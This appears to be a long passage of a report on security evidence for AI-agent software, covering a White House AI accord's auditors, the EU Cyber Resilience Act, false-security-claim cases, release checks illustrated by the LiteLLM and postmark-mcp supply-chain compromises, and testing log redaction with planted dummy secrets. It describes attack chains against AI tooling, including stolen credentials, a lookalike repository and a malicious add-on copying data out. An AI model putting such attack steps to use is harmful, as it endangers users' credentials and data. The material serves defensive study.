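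### An outside auditor under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies committed to internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

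The accord lets each company choose its own auditor and prescribes no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The published accounts mention no rule on who may own or later employ the auditor, and no duty to publish its findings. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Established audit firms would benefit from such rules, but the concern is reasonable, because a company that can choose its auditor and keep the report private has little reason to pay for a demanding audit.

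According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed with the administration in December to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. An auditor hired on time may therefore start work before the standards exist.

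Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". For now, the accord is the only one of these American measures that could routinely produce audits in 2027, because Illinois' audits start in 2028 and California's registry opens by 2029. The accord applies only to companies that signed it, which excludes the volunteers.

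### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The American measures are about audits of companies or the auditors themselves. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, covers most products with software that connect to other devices or networks. Every manufacturer must assess its product's cybersecurity risks, document the assessment and update it as necessary while it supports the product. This is much like maintaining a threat model, since the manufacturer has to consider how people will use the product and explain how it meets the regulation's security requirements. Only some classes of product also need an outside assessment.

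| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most software, probably including the mail agent | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Password managers, browsers, operating systems | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognised standards that cover the requirements; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, container runtimes | An outside body, or an EU certification scheme |
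| Critical | Smartcards, smart-meter gateways | An EU certification scheme where the European Commission requires one; otherwise the same routes as class II |

Products in every class carry the same CE mark, so the mark alone is not evidence that an outside body examined the product. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity names that body if there was one.

Open-source software falls under the regulation only when someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Volunteers who publish the mail agent for free and don't try to make money from it have no duties as manufacturers, but a company that sold a version for the law firms' own computers would have them. The company would have to take care over the components it uses, including the volunteers' code, and report any vulnerability it found in that code to the volunteers. It would probably also ask them for their threat model and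 audit report. Manufacturers of open-source products in either "important" class can assess their own products if they publish the technical documentation.

The regulation also creates a category between volunteers and manufacturers, the open-source software steward. This is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source projects meant for commercial use. A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it is involved in development, report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. It does not need an outside audit, and the authorities cannot fine it under the regulation. The European Commission may also set up voluntary programmes through which others attest to the security of open-source software. These could eventually give volunteer projects some outside evidence at low cost.

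Under the 2024 text, the reporting duties start on 11 September 2026, and most other duties, including the risk assessment, start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

The EU's AI Act sets a cybersecurity requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's requirement, provided the manufacturer shows this in the declaration. The risk assessment should also consider attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning. The AI Act's procedure normally decides who assesses the system. But if that procedure would let the manufacturer of an "important" or "critical" product assess it alone, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedure applies to the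 cybersecurity requirements.

### When a security claim is false

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead customers about their security. In 2014 it brought a case against TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites. TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every holder each year. The FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. Visitors to those websites could not tell which seal holders TRUSTe had rechecked.

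The FTC accused the web host GoDaddy of claiming reasonable security while lacking basic protections, and of falsely claiming to comply with the Privacy Shield, a framework for transferring personal data from Europe. GoDaddy settled in 2025. The order requires it to have a security programme that an independent assessor reviews regularly. GoDaddy had not needed such outside evidence to advertise its security.

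Companies that sell to the government face a further risk under the False Claims Act. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle US Justice Department allegations that it had falsely stated that its software met cybersecurity standards, including those of ISO and NIST. A former employee had brought the case. The department argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the software.

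All three cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The cases concerned what companies told customers, and none depended on proof that a particular attack had succeeded. This kind of enforcement is unlikely to target a volunteer project and more likely to target the company selling the hosted mail agent, even if that company copied the false claim "independently audited" from the volunteers' home page. The Illinois Act also bars the largest developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they comply with their own safety plans, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

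The best-known recent accusation in the AI industry concerns Delve, a startup founded in 2023 that uses AI agents to collect evidence for SOC 2 and similar reports. One of its founders told Inc. in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers. In March, the anonymous writer deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the company of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that then approved them without proper checks. The writer also alleged that Delve skipped major requirements while telling clients they were fully compliant.

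IANS, a security research firm, treats these as allegations in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Neither publication is a finding by a court, regulator or accounting body, and neither establishes that any particular customer's certificate was unfounded. Using software to gather evidence is proper as long as the auditors test the evidence and reach their own conclusions. If Delve wrote the conclusions itself, as the writer alleges, the reports contained no independent judgement.

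AB 1405's ban on auditors reviewing their own work would address part of this problem, but the law probably doesn't cover most SOC 2 reports. A customer can still look up the accounting firm's licence and ask the firm whether it issued the report and which controls it tested. IANS warns that if the certificates are flawed, liability may fall on the companies that relied on them. A company in that position would do well to have another firm repeat the examination and to stop citing the old report in the meantime.

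## What release checks show about the shipped version

A law firm can hold a SOC 2 report and Example Security's audit and still not know whether the mail agent it is about to install contains the audited code. After the audit, the maintainers merged more changes, a build service turned the source into a package, a package index stored it, and an installer fetched it. Someone can alter the program at any of these steps. Each release check covers only some of them, and people easily mistake a pass on one check for a pass on another.

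### What goes into each check and what comes out

| Check | Input | Output | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The source at one commit, and cases the maintainers thought of | Pass or fail for each case | The program behaves as intended in those cases |
| Static analysis | The source, and rules that describe risky patterns | Suspect lines | The tool found none of those patterns |
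| Dependency scan | The dependencies with their versions, and a database of advisories | Matches | The database listed no problem with these versions on the day of the scan |
| Model file scan | A model file | Code that would run when a program loads the file | The scanner recognised nothing dangerous in the file |
| Component list | The source or the finished package | The names and versions of its parts | Whether a part named in a later advisory is inside, if the list is complete |
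| Signature | The file, its signature and a public key | Valid or invalid | Whoever controls the signing key signed exactly this file |
| Build provenance | The file, a signed build record, and the source and builder the user expects | Match or mismatch | The expected build service made this file from the expected source |
| Reproducible build | The same commit and tools on a second machine | The same file or a different one | The first machine added nothing of its own |

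Tests and static analysis normally run on the source, so a pass is evidence about a commit, not about the file that owners download.

Model files need their own scan because some formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when a program loads the file. The mail agent uses a hosted model and ships no model file. If the maintainers bundled a small spam-filter model, a clean scan of its file would not show how the filter handles a hostile message.

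A component list, or software bill of materials (SBOM), becomes useful when somebody finds a problem later. OSV (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 as affected by the March compromise. A company with component lists could search them for those versions, even for programs that included LiteLLM only as a dependency of a dependency.

A signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. It would be valid even if the maintainers signed malware or a version 2.1 with an "always allow" button that lets a stranger's command through.

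SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how far a user can trust a build record. At build level 1, the project supplies a record of how it made the package. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the project's build steps. No level requires anyone to look for flaws in the code. The user also has to know which repository to expect, since a genuine record can name the wrong one.

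A reproducible build gives the strongest link between source and package, but it takes work. Two machines must turn the same commit into byte-for-byte identical files, and even a timestamp inside the package can prevent this. Once independent builders get the same file, an attacker would have had to tamper with each of their machines, or with a tool they all use, to alter the build.

### From the audited commit to the package

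Example Security's report lists the Git commit that the auditors read. Git calculates a commit's hash from the entire source and its history, so changing one character produces a different hash. Suppose the report lists `4c1f9e2`. An owner downloads version 2.0, confirms that the file matches its build record, and sees in that record that the build service used commit `9ad07b3`. The hashes differ, so version 2.0 was not built from the exact commit the auditors read.

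The hashes cannot show how much has changed. For that, the owner runs `git diff 4c1f9e2 9ad07b3`, which lists every difference between the two commits:

| File | Lines changed | What changed | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| `attachments/convert.py` | 46 | The repair of the file-name flaw | Example Security, in the fix review |
| `approval/window.py` | 2 | Long commands now fit on one line | None |
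| `logs/writer.py` | 61 | A new log format | None, and logging was never in scope |
| `requirements.lock` | 2 | A newer version of the library that downloads mail | None |

The smallest changes here deserve the most attention. Fitting a long command on one line may hide its end from the owner who has to approve it. The two lines in `requirements.lock` may bring in thousands of new lines of other people's code that don't appear in the diff.

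The maintainers can now accurately say that version 2.0 comes from commit `9ad07b3`, which differs from the audited commit in four files, and that the auditors have reviewed the changes to one of those files. They could have avoided shipping unreviewed changes by freezing the code during the fix review and releasing the last commit the auditors checked.

If a package has no build record, an owner can unpack it and compare it with the source that the project tagged for that version. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), a blog post from Mozilla.ai, which makes a rival to LiteLLM, recommends this check for critical dependencies. It works well for Python packages, which often consist mostly of readable text, but for compiled programs it usually requires a reproducible build.

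After the March attack, LiteLLM published this kind of evidence in its *Security Update* (2026), which gives a SHA-256 hash and a matching commit for 20 Python packages and 20 Docker images (ready-to-run copies of the program). Version 1.81.15 appears in both lists with different commits, `2e819656cee9` for the package and `20bf3aa8070a` for the image, so an audit of "version 1.81.15" would be ambiguous. LiteLLM says it "audited" these releases, but its staff checked only for known traces of the attack and for differences between each file and its commit, not for ordinary flaws.

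### Apache Magpie's install methods

How users install Apache Magpie, the set of prompts and tools for open-source maintainers, determines which integrity check they get. A marketplace install follows the main development branch and is encrypted in transit from GitHub, but it isn't signed. Magpie's maintainers treat the signed source release as the canonical version. They list installation from a Git branch as unsupported and for work in progress only, and nothing cryptographically pins what the user receives.

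The signed release is older than the code the threat model describes, so a careful user who chooses it for its signature gets a verifiable copy that the threat model does not describe. The user can instead get something close to the described code, but without a signature.

A marketplace user can find out which commit the marketplace delivered and compare it with `7d31a723d`, the commit in the threat model's header. The comparison shows what has changed since the maintainers checked their claims, but not whether a second person approved the changes. The project doesn't require that approval.

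A signed release of the current code would give users both, but the maintainers would have to publish new ones often enough to keep up with a branch that changes constantly.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

The March attack probably began with a release check. LiteLLM's automated build ran Trivy, another company's security scanner, and LiteLLM believes it was compromised through that scanner. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March and altered 75 of the 76 version tags of the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's automated builds. A scanner that runs alongside publishing credentials can leak them, so a project should pin the scanner to an exact commit and run it without access to those credentials.

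On 24 March the attacker uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, the public Python package index. Both collected passwords and cloud keys. In 1.82.8 the malware ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. The source on GitHub did not contain the malware, so an auditor who read only the repository would have missed it.

FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malicious package, describes the attack in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). One of its engineers noticed the malware because a bug in it crashed a machine. LiteLLM had been installed there as a dependency of a plugin for the coding assistant Cursor. FutureSearch found no tag or release for 1.82.8 on GitHub, so users had no matching source to compare the package with.

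The figure of nearly 47,000 downloads in about three hours combines two measurements. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in PyPI's logs over 46 minutes. The three hours match the window in NHS England Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), which puts the upload at 10:39 UTC and the quarantine at 13:38. LiteLLM puts the window at about 40 minutes.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads and a quarantine 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. PyPI ran the index and imposed the quarantine, so its numbers are probably the best. It also received the first report 79 minutes after the upload, which is hard to reconcile with a quarantine after 40 minutes. The count of 47,000 downloads is therefore probably too low.

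Many of these downloads happened automatically. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs had no fixed version and fetched the newest one. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact hash of every package, so the installer rejects any other file.

### A signed malicious release in October

According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, after March the company moved releases to a private repository, signed its Docker images, and tied publishing to one account on one office laptop. It also adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces long-lived passwords with short-lived tokens for a specific build workflow. In a post about the new process, LiteLLM (2026) announced SLSA provenance and hoped users could be confident that releases were "safe and from us". Provenance can help show that a release came from LiteLLM, but not that it is safe.

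On 21 October an attacker got a malicious version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM through the new process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key committed to a public repository in May. The exposed key led to the theft of three GitHub tokens.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes how the attacker used three engineers' accounts. The attacker used one to change the release workflow and start the release, another to approve it, and the third to delete the workflow records. Requiring a second person to approve the release did not stop the attacker, because the attacker had a second person's account.

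The altered workflow took its source from `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the real repository, `BerriAI/litellm`. According to LiteLLM (2026), the company's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the result. The signature was genuine, so a user who checked only the signature would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The build record for the Docker image named the lookalike repository. A program that compared this name with the expected one would have rejected the image, although a person might have missed the hyphen. Comparing the package with the official source tag would also have revealed the malware, because the tag did not contain it.

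The Mozilla.ai post claimed in the spring that Trusted Publishers "eliminates the attack vector entirely" and that a compromised developer account cannot publish a malicious package when Trusted Publishers is the only route to PyPI. This is true of a stolen PyPI password, but an attacker with enough GitHub permissions can change the trusted workflow itself, as was shown in October.

Since November, LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored key, so there is no long-lived key to steal. This would probably not have prevented the October release, because the attacker controlled the signing workflow.

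### postmark-mcp and a publisher who turns

In both LiteLLM attacks, an outsider got around the project's normal process. With postmark-mcp, the add-on for agents mentioned earlier, the publisher itself added the line that copied data out. An honest publisher would have released the fifteen clean versions that came before, but so would a patient dishonest one trying to gain users. On Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, that history therefore provides almost no evidence about the publisher's intentions.

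| Check | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and static analysis of the public source | Would have passed it | Would have passed it | Would probably have passed it, unless a test watched where data went |
| Dependency scan | Would have passed it until an advisory appeared | Would have passed it until an advisory appeared | Would have passed it until an advisory appeared |
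| Model file scan | Does not apply: the malware was not in a model file | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Component list | Would have helped find affected computers afterwards | Would have helped find affected computers afterwards | Would have helped find affected computers afterwards |
| Signature | Would have caught it only if users already required one | Passed it | Would have passed it if the publisher signed releases |
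| Provenance, with the expected repository | Would have caught it if the project had already published build records | Would have caught the Docker image | Would have passed it |
| Reproducible build or comparison with tagged source | Would have caught it | Would have caught it | Would have passed it if the public source contained the line |
| Reading the difference from the previous package | Would have caught it, with a careful reader | Harder, because the malware was compiled | Would have caught it, with a careful reader |

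The postmark-mcp column is largely inference, because signatures and provenance confirm that a package comes from its publisher, and here the publisher was the attacker. A user's best defence was to read the changes before upgrading. That is realistic for an add-on that gains one line, but not for an agent with hundreds of dependencies that change every week.

PyPI suggests a measure that takes less work, the dependency cooldown, in which the installer ignores releases published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM releases, because PyPI or the project withdrew each within about three hours. A cooldown works only if other people find the problem in the meantime, and it can delay urgent security fixes. It would have helped with postmark-mcp only if someone had noticed the new line within three days.

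### Tables that link claims to evidence

Some projects publish a table that pairs each security claim with the file or test behind it. GaugeWright's *Verifying the security claims* does this for a desktop program that runs AI agents. One claim is that the program denies an action whenever the required permission is missing, out of date or uncertain. The table points to `fail-closed.qnt`, a formal model in the Quint language. A checker searches the model for any case where an uncertain permission lets an action through.

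A reader can repeat the check without installing GaugeWright:

1. Download the repository and install the Quint checker.
2. Run `scripts/check-models.sh invariants`, which should find no violations.
3. Open `fail-closed.qnt` and change `FAIL_OPEN` from `false` to `true`. This plants a bug that allows actions when permission is uncertain.
4. Run the same command again. It should now report a violation.

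The last two steps matter because a check that passes with or without the bug gives no evidence that the bug is absent. GaugeWright's automated checks plant bugs like this on every change and block the change if any of them goes undetected.

However, the planted bug is in the model rather than the program that users run. GaugeWright writes some of the same rules in its program code and tests them on random inputs. A sceptical reader could plant the same bug there and see whether those tests fail. They could also confirm that the running program calls the tested code, since EverythingOS had an isolation component that nothing used.

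GaugeWright discloses what the table leaves out. A threat model cannot catch a leak through a channel that nobody included in it. Outside certification and a penetration test are only planned, and some rows describe features that work only in a test environment. GaugeWright also has no component list and does not sign its builds. Readers can check the claims against the source, but they have no signature linking the installer to that source.

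Some release pages list checks without stating which claim each one supports. CryptoDesk AI's *Audit Trail* lists build verification, tests and "security audit scanning" for an early desktop release. It discloses that the release is unsigned, but it names no outside auditor, commit or individual test. "Release checks" would be a more accurate title, because visitors could take "Audit Trail" to mean that an outsider had audited the program.

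For the mail agent, a useful row would start with the promise that no command reaches the shell without the owner's approval. The maintainers would then list the test that tries to get a command past the approval window, the commit on which it last passed, and the hash of the package that the build service made from that commit. They would also list the commit that Example Security audited, so that readers could compare it with the released one.

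## What a redaction check can and cannot show

Version 2.0 of the mail agent ships with sample logs that the maintainers recorded on their own mailboxes. The package's signature and build record would be valid even if one of those logs contained a maintainer's password. The maintainers therefore redact the logs by removing secrets and personal data or replacing them with something harmless. A redaction check then tests whether they succeeded. Owners also need to redact and check their own logs, because they paste them into public bug reports.

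### Where the mail agent can leak

Most programs log more than they should. Agents make this worse because they keep copying text between places that have different readers.

| Place | What can end up there | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Whole messages, attachments, results of earlier commands | The company that hosts the model |
| Tool output | The agent's own keys, if a command prints the computer's settings | The hosting company, and anyone who sees the log |
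| Activity logs | Every message and command | Visitors to the public bug tracker |
| Support bundles | Logs, settings and recent errors in one archive | The maintainers, or the public |
| Test recordings | Real replies from a mail server, saved so that tests can run offline | Anyone who downloads the source |
| Screenshots | Whatever else was on the screen | Visitors to the bug tracker |
| Packaged files | Anything the build picked up by mistake | Everyone who installs the program |

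A scanner that reads only text will miss a password in a screenshot and everything in a compressed archive it doesn't unpack.

### Ways to find and replace secrets

The simplest redaction method is exact matching. The mail agent has its own key for the hosted model, so it can delete every copy of that string from a log. This rarely removes anything harmless, but it works only on values the program already has, and only where they appear unchanged.

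Many services issue keys with a fixed prefix and length. A scanner can find these with patterns, usually regular expressions, without knowing any particular key. For keys with no known shape, it can measure how random a string looks. The usual score is Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the string's characters that are character $i$. The word "password" scores 2.75 bits per character, while a random 32-character key of letters, digits and symbols usually scores above 4. Randomness scores therefore miss weak passwords that people chose, and they flag harmless strings such as file hashes. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on decoy credentials, models scanners that match patterns, such as Gitleaks, scanners that combine patterns with randomness thresholds, such as TruffleHog, and scanners that use a trained classifier, such as GitGuardian.

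Personal data is harder to find because names have no fixed format. Trained detectors label text that looks like a name, address or other personal data. OpenAI released one, Privacy Filter, in April 2026. It marks eight categories, including API keys, according to the blog post *Privacy filter* (2026). Microsoft's Presidio, which is older, combines patterns and rules with a model that recognises names.

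After finding a value, a program can blank it out or replace it with a stable identifier, so that the same person is always "person 7". The identifier lets a maintainer follow one correspondent through a log without learning who it is.

### Testing whether the redaction worked

Maintainers can check a redaction by scanning the output again. If they use the scanner that did the redacting, it will almost always find nothing, whether or not secrets remain, because it misses the same things both times. A clean result from that scan scores about zero on the measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. A different scanner gives better evidence, though two scanners built on similar patterns will miss many of the same secrets.

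A stronger check searches for values that somebody already knows. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) tests an anonymiser on customer-service conversations whose annotations list the sensitive values, and counts how many of those values survive. The result is recall, the share of the sensitive values that the tool removed. Real logs seldom come with such a list, so the maintainers can make their own by planting dummy secrets. For the mail agent, this could work as follows:

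1. Generate 50 dummy keys, passwords and phone numbers in the formats the agent handles, and save the list.
2. Put them where real ones would arrive, such as the settings, an e-mail, an attachment and the output of a command.
3. Run the agent, create a support bundle with redaction switched off, and confirm that all 50 are in it.
4. Create the bundle again with redaction on, unpack it, and search every file for each value, including encoded and partial copies.

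Without the third step, a dummy that never reached the log would count as a success. The dummies also have to look real, because some scanners skip strings that contain words like "example". TruffleHog can check whether a credential works, so it would not report any dummy if set to report only live credentials.

Berkeley Lab advises its staff to test personal-data filters on their own annotated text and to include unusual names, text in other languages, and harmless identifiers that resemble sensitive ones, such as a proposal number that looks like a phone number. It also advises measuring precision, because a filter that deletes too much makes the text useless.

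### Two calculations

Suppose a detector catches 95% of secrets, and whether it catches one doesn't depend on whether it caught another. An owner's support bundle contains 20 secrets. The detector catches all of them with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so at least one gets through with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

To bring this below 5%, the detector would have to catch about 99.7% of secrets.

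The misses may not be independent. If the 20 secrets are all keys of one type in the same kind of file, a pattern will probably catch either all of them or none. The chance of a leak is then closer to 5%, but the leak would include all 20.

If the maintainers plant 50 dummy secrets and the redactor removes every one, they can say with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that it misses fewer than about 6% of secrets in those formats and positions. A redactor that missed 6% would leave at least one secret in a 20-secret bundle about 71% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the leak risk for such a bundle is below 5%, they would need to plant about 1,170 dummies and have the redactor remove them all.

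A redaction check that uses planted dummy data tests only the formats planted. If all 50 dummies in a check are API keys, the redactor might still miss every home address.

### How much detectors find

Recent measurements vary so much that a single recall figure for a detector means little. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (October 2026) compares detectors' recall after setting each to the same false-positive rate, 0.25% on a set of chatbot conversations. The paper's model found 99.9% of e-mail addresses. Nvidia's GLiNER model found 99.4% of them, but only 70.7% of credit card numbers. Scores also depend on who labelled the data. On the same driver's licence examples, the paper's model scored 94.9% against one set of labels and 59.8% against the dataset's original labels.

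*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tests secret scanners by varying the text around each credential. Mishra generated credentials from a scanner's own patterns and placed them in contexts where real ones occur, such as a quoted setting or a function call. The main scanner tested, which Mishra had built, detected at least 99.8% of credentials in each of ten contexts, but only 52% when the credential ended in a hyphen.

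The regular expressions failed because they require a word boundary after the credential. A boundary exists only where a letter, digit or underscore meets any other character, so there is none between a hyphen and a quotation mark. Two rules failed completely, and three matched a shortened version of the credential. A shortened match is enough for a scanner that only raises alarms, but a redactor that used it would leave the end of the key in the log.

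All 2,054 of the project's tests had passed, because people who write test credentials by hand seldom end them in a hyphen. Planting 50 random dummy credentials might also miss the flaw. In one common token format, about 1 token in 64 has an ending that triggers it, so a set of 50 random tokens would miss it about 46% of the time. Mishra's first fix made two rules fail on a case they had handled correctly, and only rerunning the whole set of contexts exposed this.

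Gitleaks has a different flaw in that it accepts only certain characters after a credential, so in some contexts it misses six of the nine types it can detect. TruffleHog didn't have this problem but recognised the fewest types. Mishra doesn't rank the three, because the comparison covers only ten types of credential and none of the differences in recall is statistically significant.

*Secrets That Survive Everything*, the study of exposed credentials in web applications, gave four of its tools extra rules for six of the most common credential formats in the collection. These four tools would probably have done worse with their default settings. Another program, which is mainly a web crawler, found 2 of the 194 credentials.

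Privacy Filter shows how far a detector's results can fall on unfamiliar text. At release, the model scored 96% on a synthetic benchmark by F1, which combines precision and recall. In August, Uppala (2026) published tests of it on 32 benchmarks in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, and the table below includes some of the results. The last row comes from *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026), which ran Privacy Filter on 100 samples that ship with the model.

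| Text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic personal data (AI4Privacy) | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| English customer support | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| English financial documents | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Medical questions | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Legal questions | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| The model's bundled samples | 0.62 | 0.63 |

On medical questions, about two in three of the passages the redaction tool marked were not personal data by the benchmark's standard. In financial documents it missed half of the personal data, mostly details in running text, such as an employer's name. Its F1 scores for people's names were 0.03 in Ukrainian and 0.04 in Persian, compared with 0.40 in English on the same benchmark, so owners who write in Ukrainian or Persian could not rely on it.

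Some of these scores may be too harsh. Uppala counts a detection only if it covers exactly the right characters, so marking "Jane Smith," with the comma is an error even though it would hide the name. OpenAI (2026) also found, when reviewing the model's apparent errors for its model card, that many were mistakes in the benchmark's labels. It reports corrected scores alongside the original ones. OpenAI benefits from that correction, but labelling mistakes are common in hand-labelled and synthetic data.

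*REDACT* (June 2026), a benchmark, tests the most sensitive kinds of personal data separately. Presidio found 7% of these, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither of which is a current model. Presidio also found only 2% of partial mentions and 7% of disguised ones. A large model therefore looks like the better redactor, but if another company hosts it, the log's owner has to send that company the unredacted log.

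### Copies that the redactor never reads

Even a good detector can't protect text that the program never passes to it. LangSmith, a service that records what language-model programs do, lets developers hide a model's outputs. When a reply arrived in pieces, LangSmith's client library also saved each piece in a list of events. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2583* (2026), the redaction code processed the inputs and outputs but not that list, so the full text still reached LangSmith. OSV's *CVE-2026-41182* (2026) lists the fixed versions as 0.5.19 for JavaScript and 0.7.31 for Python.

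A test that looked only at the output field would have missed the flaw, which a search of the whole stored record for a planted phrase would have revealed. Developers who fix such a flaw by scanning each piece separately could create another, because a key split across two pieces matches no pattern in either.

OpenClaw's maintainers fixed five leaks of this general kind between February and June 2026, in different parts of the program:

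- A status request returned raw settings to users with read-only access, according to OSV's *GHSA-8mh7-phf8-xgfm* (2026). The maintainers advised owners to replace any Discord tokens that might have leaked.
- Passwords inside web addresses escaped redaction. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-30538* (2026) records the fix in version 2026.3.22.
- The redaction left out the private signing key for Nostr, a messaging protocol, as GitLab's *GHSA-jjw7-3vjf-fg5j* (2026) reports.
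- One request returned the settings several times under different names. The program redacted some copies but not the two called `sourceConfig` and `runtimeConfig`, which contained API keys, according to OSV's *GHSA-8372-7vhw-cm6q* (2026).
- OSV's *CVE-2026-62211* (2026) describes a way around redaction in the feature that exports records of an agent's activity.

Most of these leaks happen because the software hides only the fields someone remembered to list, so every new field or copy is visible until somebody notices. The maintainers chose a safer design for the status request. The reply gives only the name of each required setting and whether the owner has filled it in, so a forgotten field stays hidden.

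Metadata can also reveal private matters after a redactor has cleaned the text. The mail agent might remove every name from a log but leave the attachment name `divorce-settlement-draft.pdf`. Some details identify a person only in combination. A detector that looks for names or numbers would not mark "the vet", "our village" or "her retirement in May". Each is harmless alone, but together they may identify one woman.

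### Files that should not be in the package

On 31 March 2026 the researcher Chaofan Shou found the source code of Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code in its public package. Version 2.1.88 contained a source map, a file that developers use to trace compressed code back to the original. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that people copied the code to several public repositories within hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the code had more than 512,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files.

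Anthropic said that the package exposed no customer data or credentials and blamed human error in packaging. If so, the package would have passed a scan for secrets, because source code doesn't match the formats that scanners look for. A much simpler check would be useful here, in which the build compares the files in the finished package with a list of the files that belong there and stops if it finds an extra one.

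According to NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026), the same kind of exposure happened in 2025 and Anthropic fixed it, but it happened again. A file-list check on every release would probably have caught the second leak.

A check on the package could not have caught the close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had also left open to the public days before the March leak. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that these included a draft announcement of an unreleased model.

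### Apache Magpie's redactor

People who report vulnerabilities to an open-source project sometimes mention others, such as a colleague or a victim. Apache Magpie's *RFC-AI-0003* (2026) describes a redactor that replaces those other people's names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, online handles and postal addresses before a model processes the report. The redactor has no category for passwords or keys. When a draft reply needs a real name, another program restores it just before the draft is sent.

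Each identifier is a letter for the type followed by the first six hexadecimal digits of the value's SHA-256 hash, as in `N-a3f9d2`. Two maintainers on different computers therefore get the same identifier for the same person without sharing any data. But anyone who suspects that `N-a3f9d2` is a particular person can hash that person's name and compare. Apache Magpie's threat model states this limit and calls the identifiers pseudonyms, not encryption.

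Six hexadecimal digits allow about 16.8 million combinations. An outsider who tries a list of a million names would expect only 0.06 accidental matches per identifier, so any match is probably the right person. IP addresses are even easier to attack, because an outsider can hash all 4.3 billion addresses of the older type (IPv4). That narrows each identifier to about 256 candidates, and knowing the person's internet provider may be enough to identify the right one.

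A keyed hash would prevent this, because an outsider cannot compute it without the secret key. According to Redgate's *How to anonymize PII in LLM pipelines (5 key techniques explained)*, the protection fails if the key leaks. Magpie's maintainers would also have to share the key with everyone who handles reports, which the current design avoids.

The redactor deliberately leaves the reporter's identity visible because the security team has to reply and give credit. By default it also leaves the identities of the project's collaborators visible, but a setting can change that.

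The redactor also doesn't search for personal data. The model following the skill's prompt has to pass it each value to replace, so its 48 unit tests can all pass even if the model overlooks a name in a report. The agent fetches the message, picks out the names and then calls the redactor, which suggests that the agent's own model has already read them. Magpie's stated goal is that these details never enter a model's context unredacted. Magpie treats the Claude Code instance that runs its skills as approved for the data it handles, though Apache's privacy and legal officers have not yet confirmed this. The redactor may mainly protect the data in later steps and from other models.

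The two documents also differ on which mail the redactor covers. In the design document, it processes mail to the security list, while mail to the private list goes unredacted to approved models only. In the threat model's section on outputs, only private-list mail passes through the redactor. The maintainers could find out which lists it covers by sending a message with a planted name to each.

### Pangolin's redaction for each task

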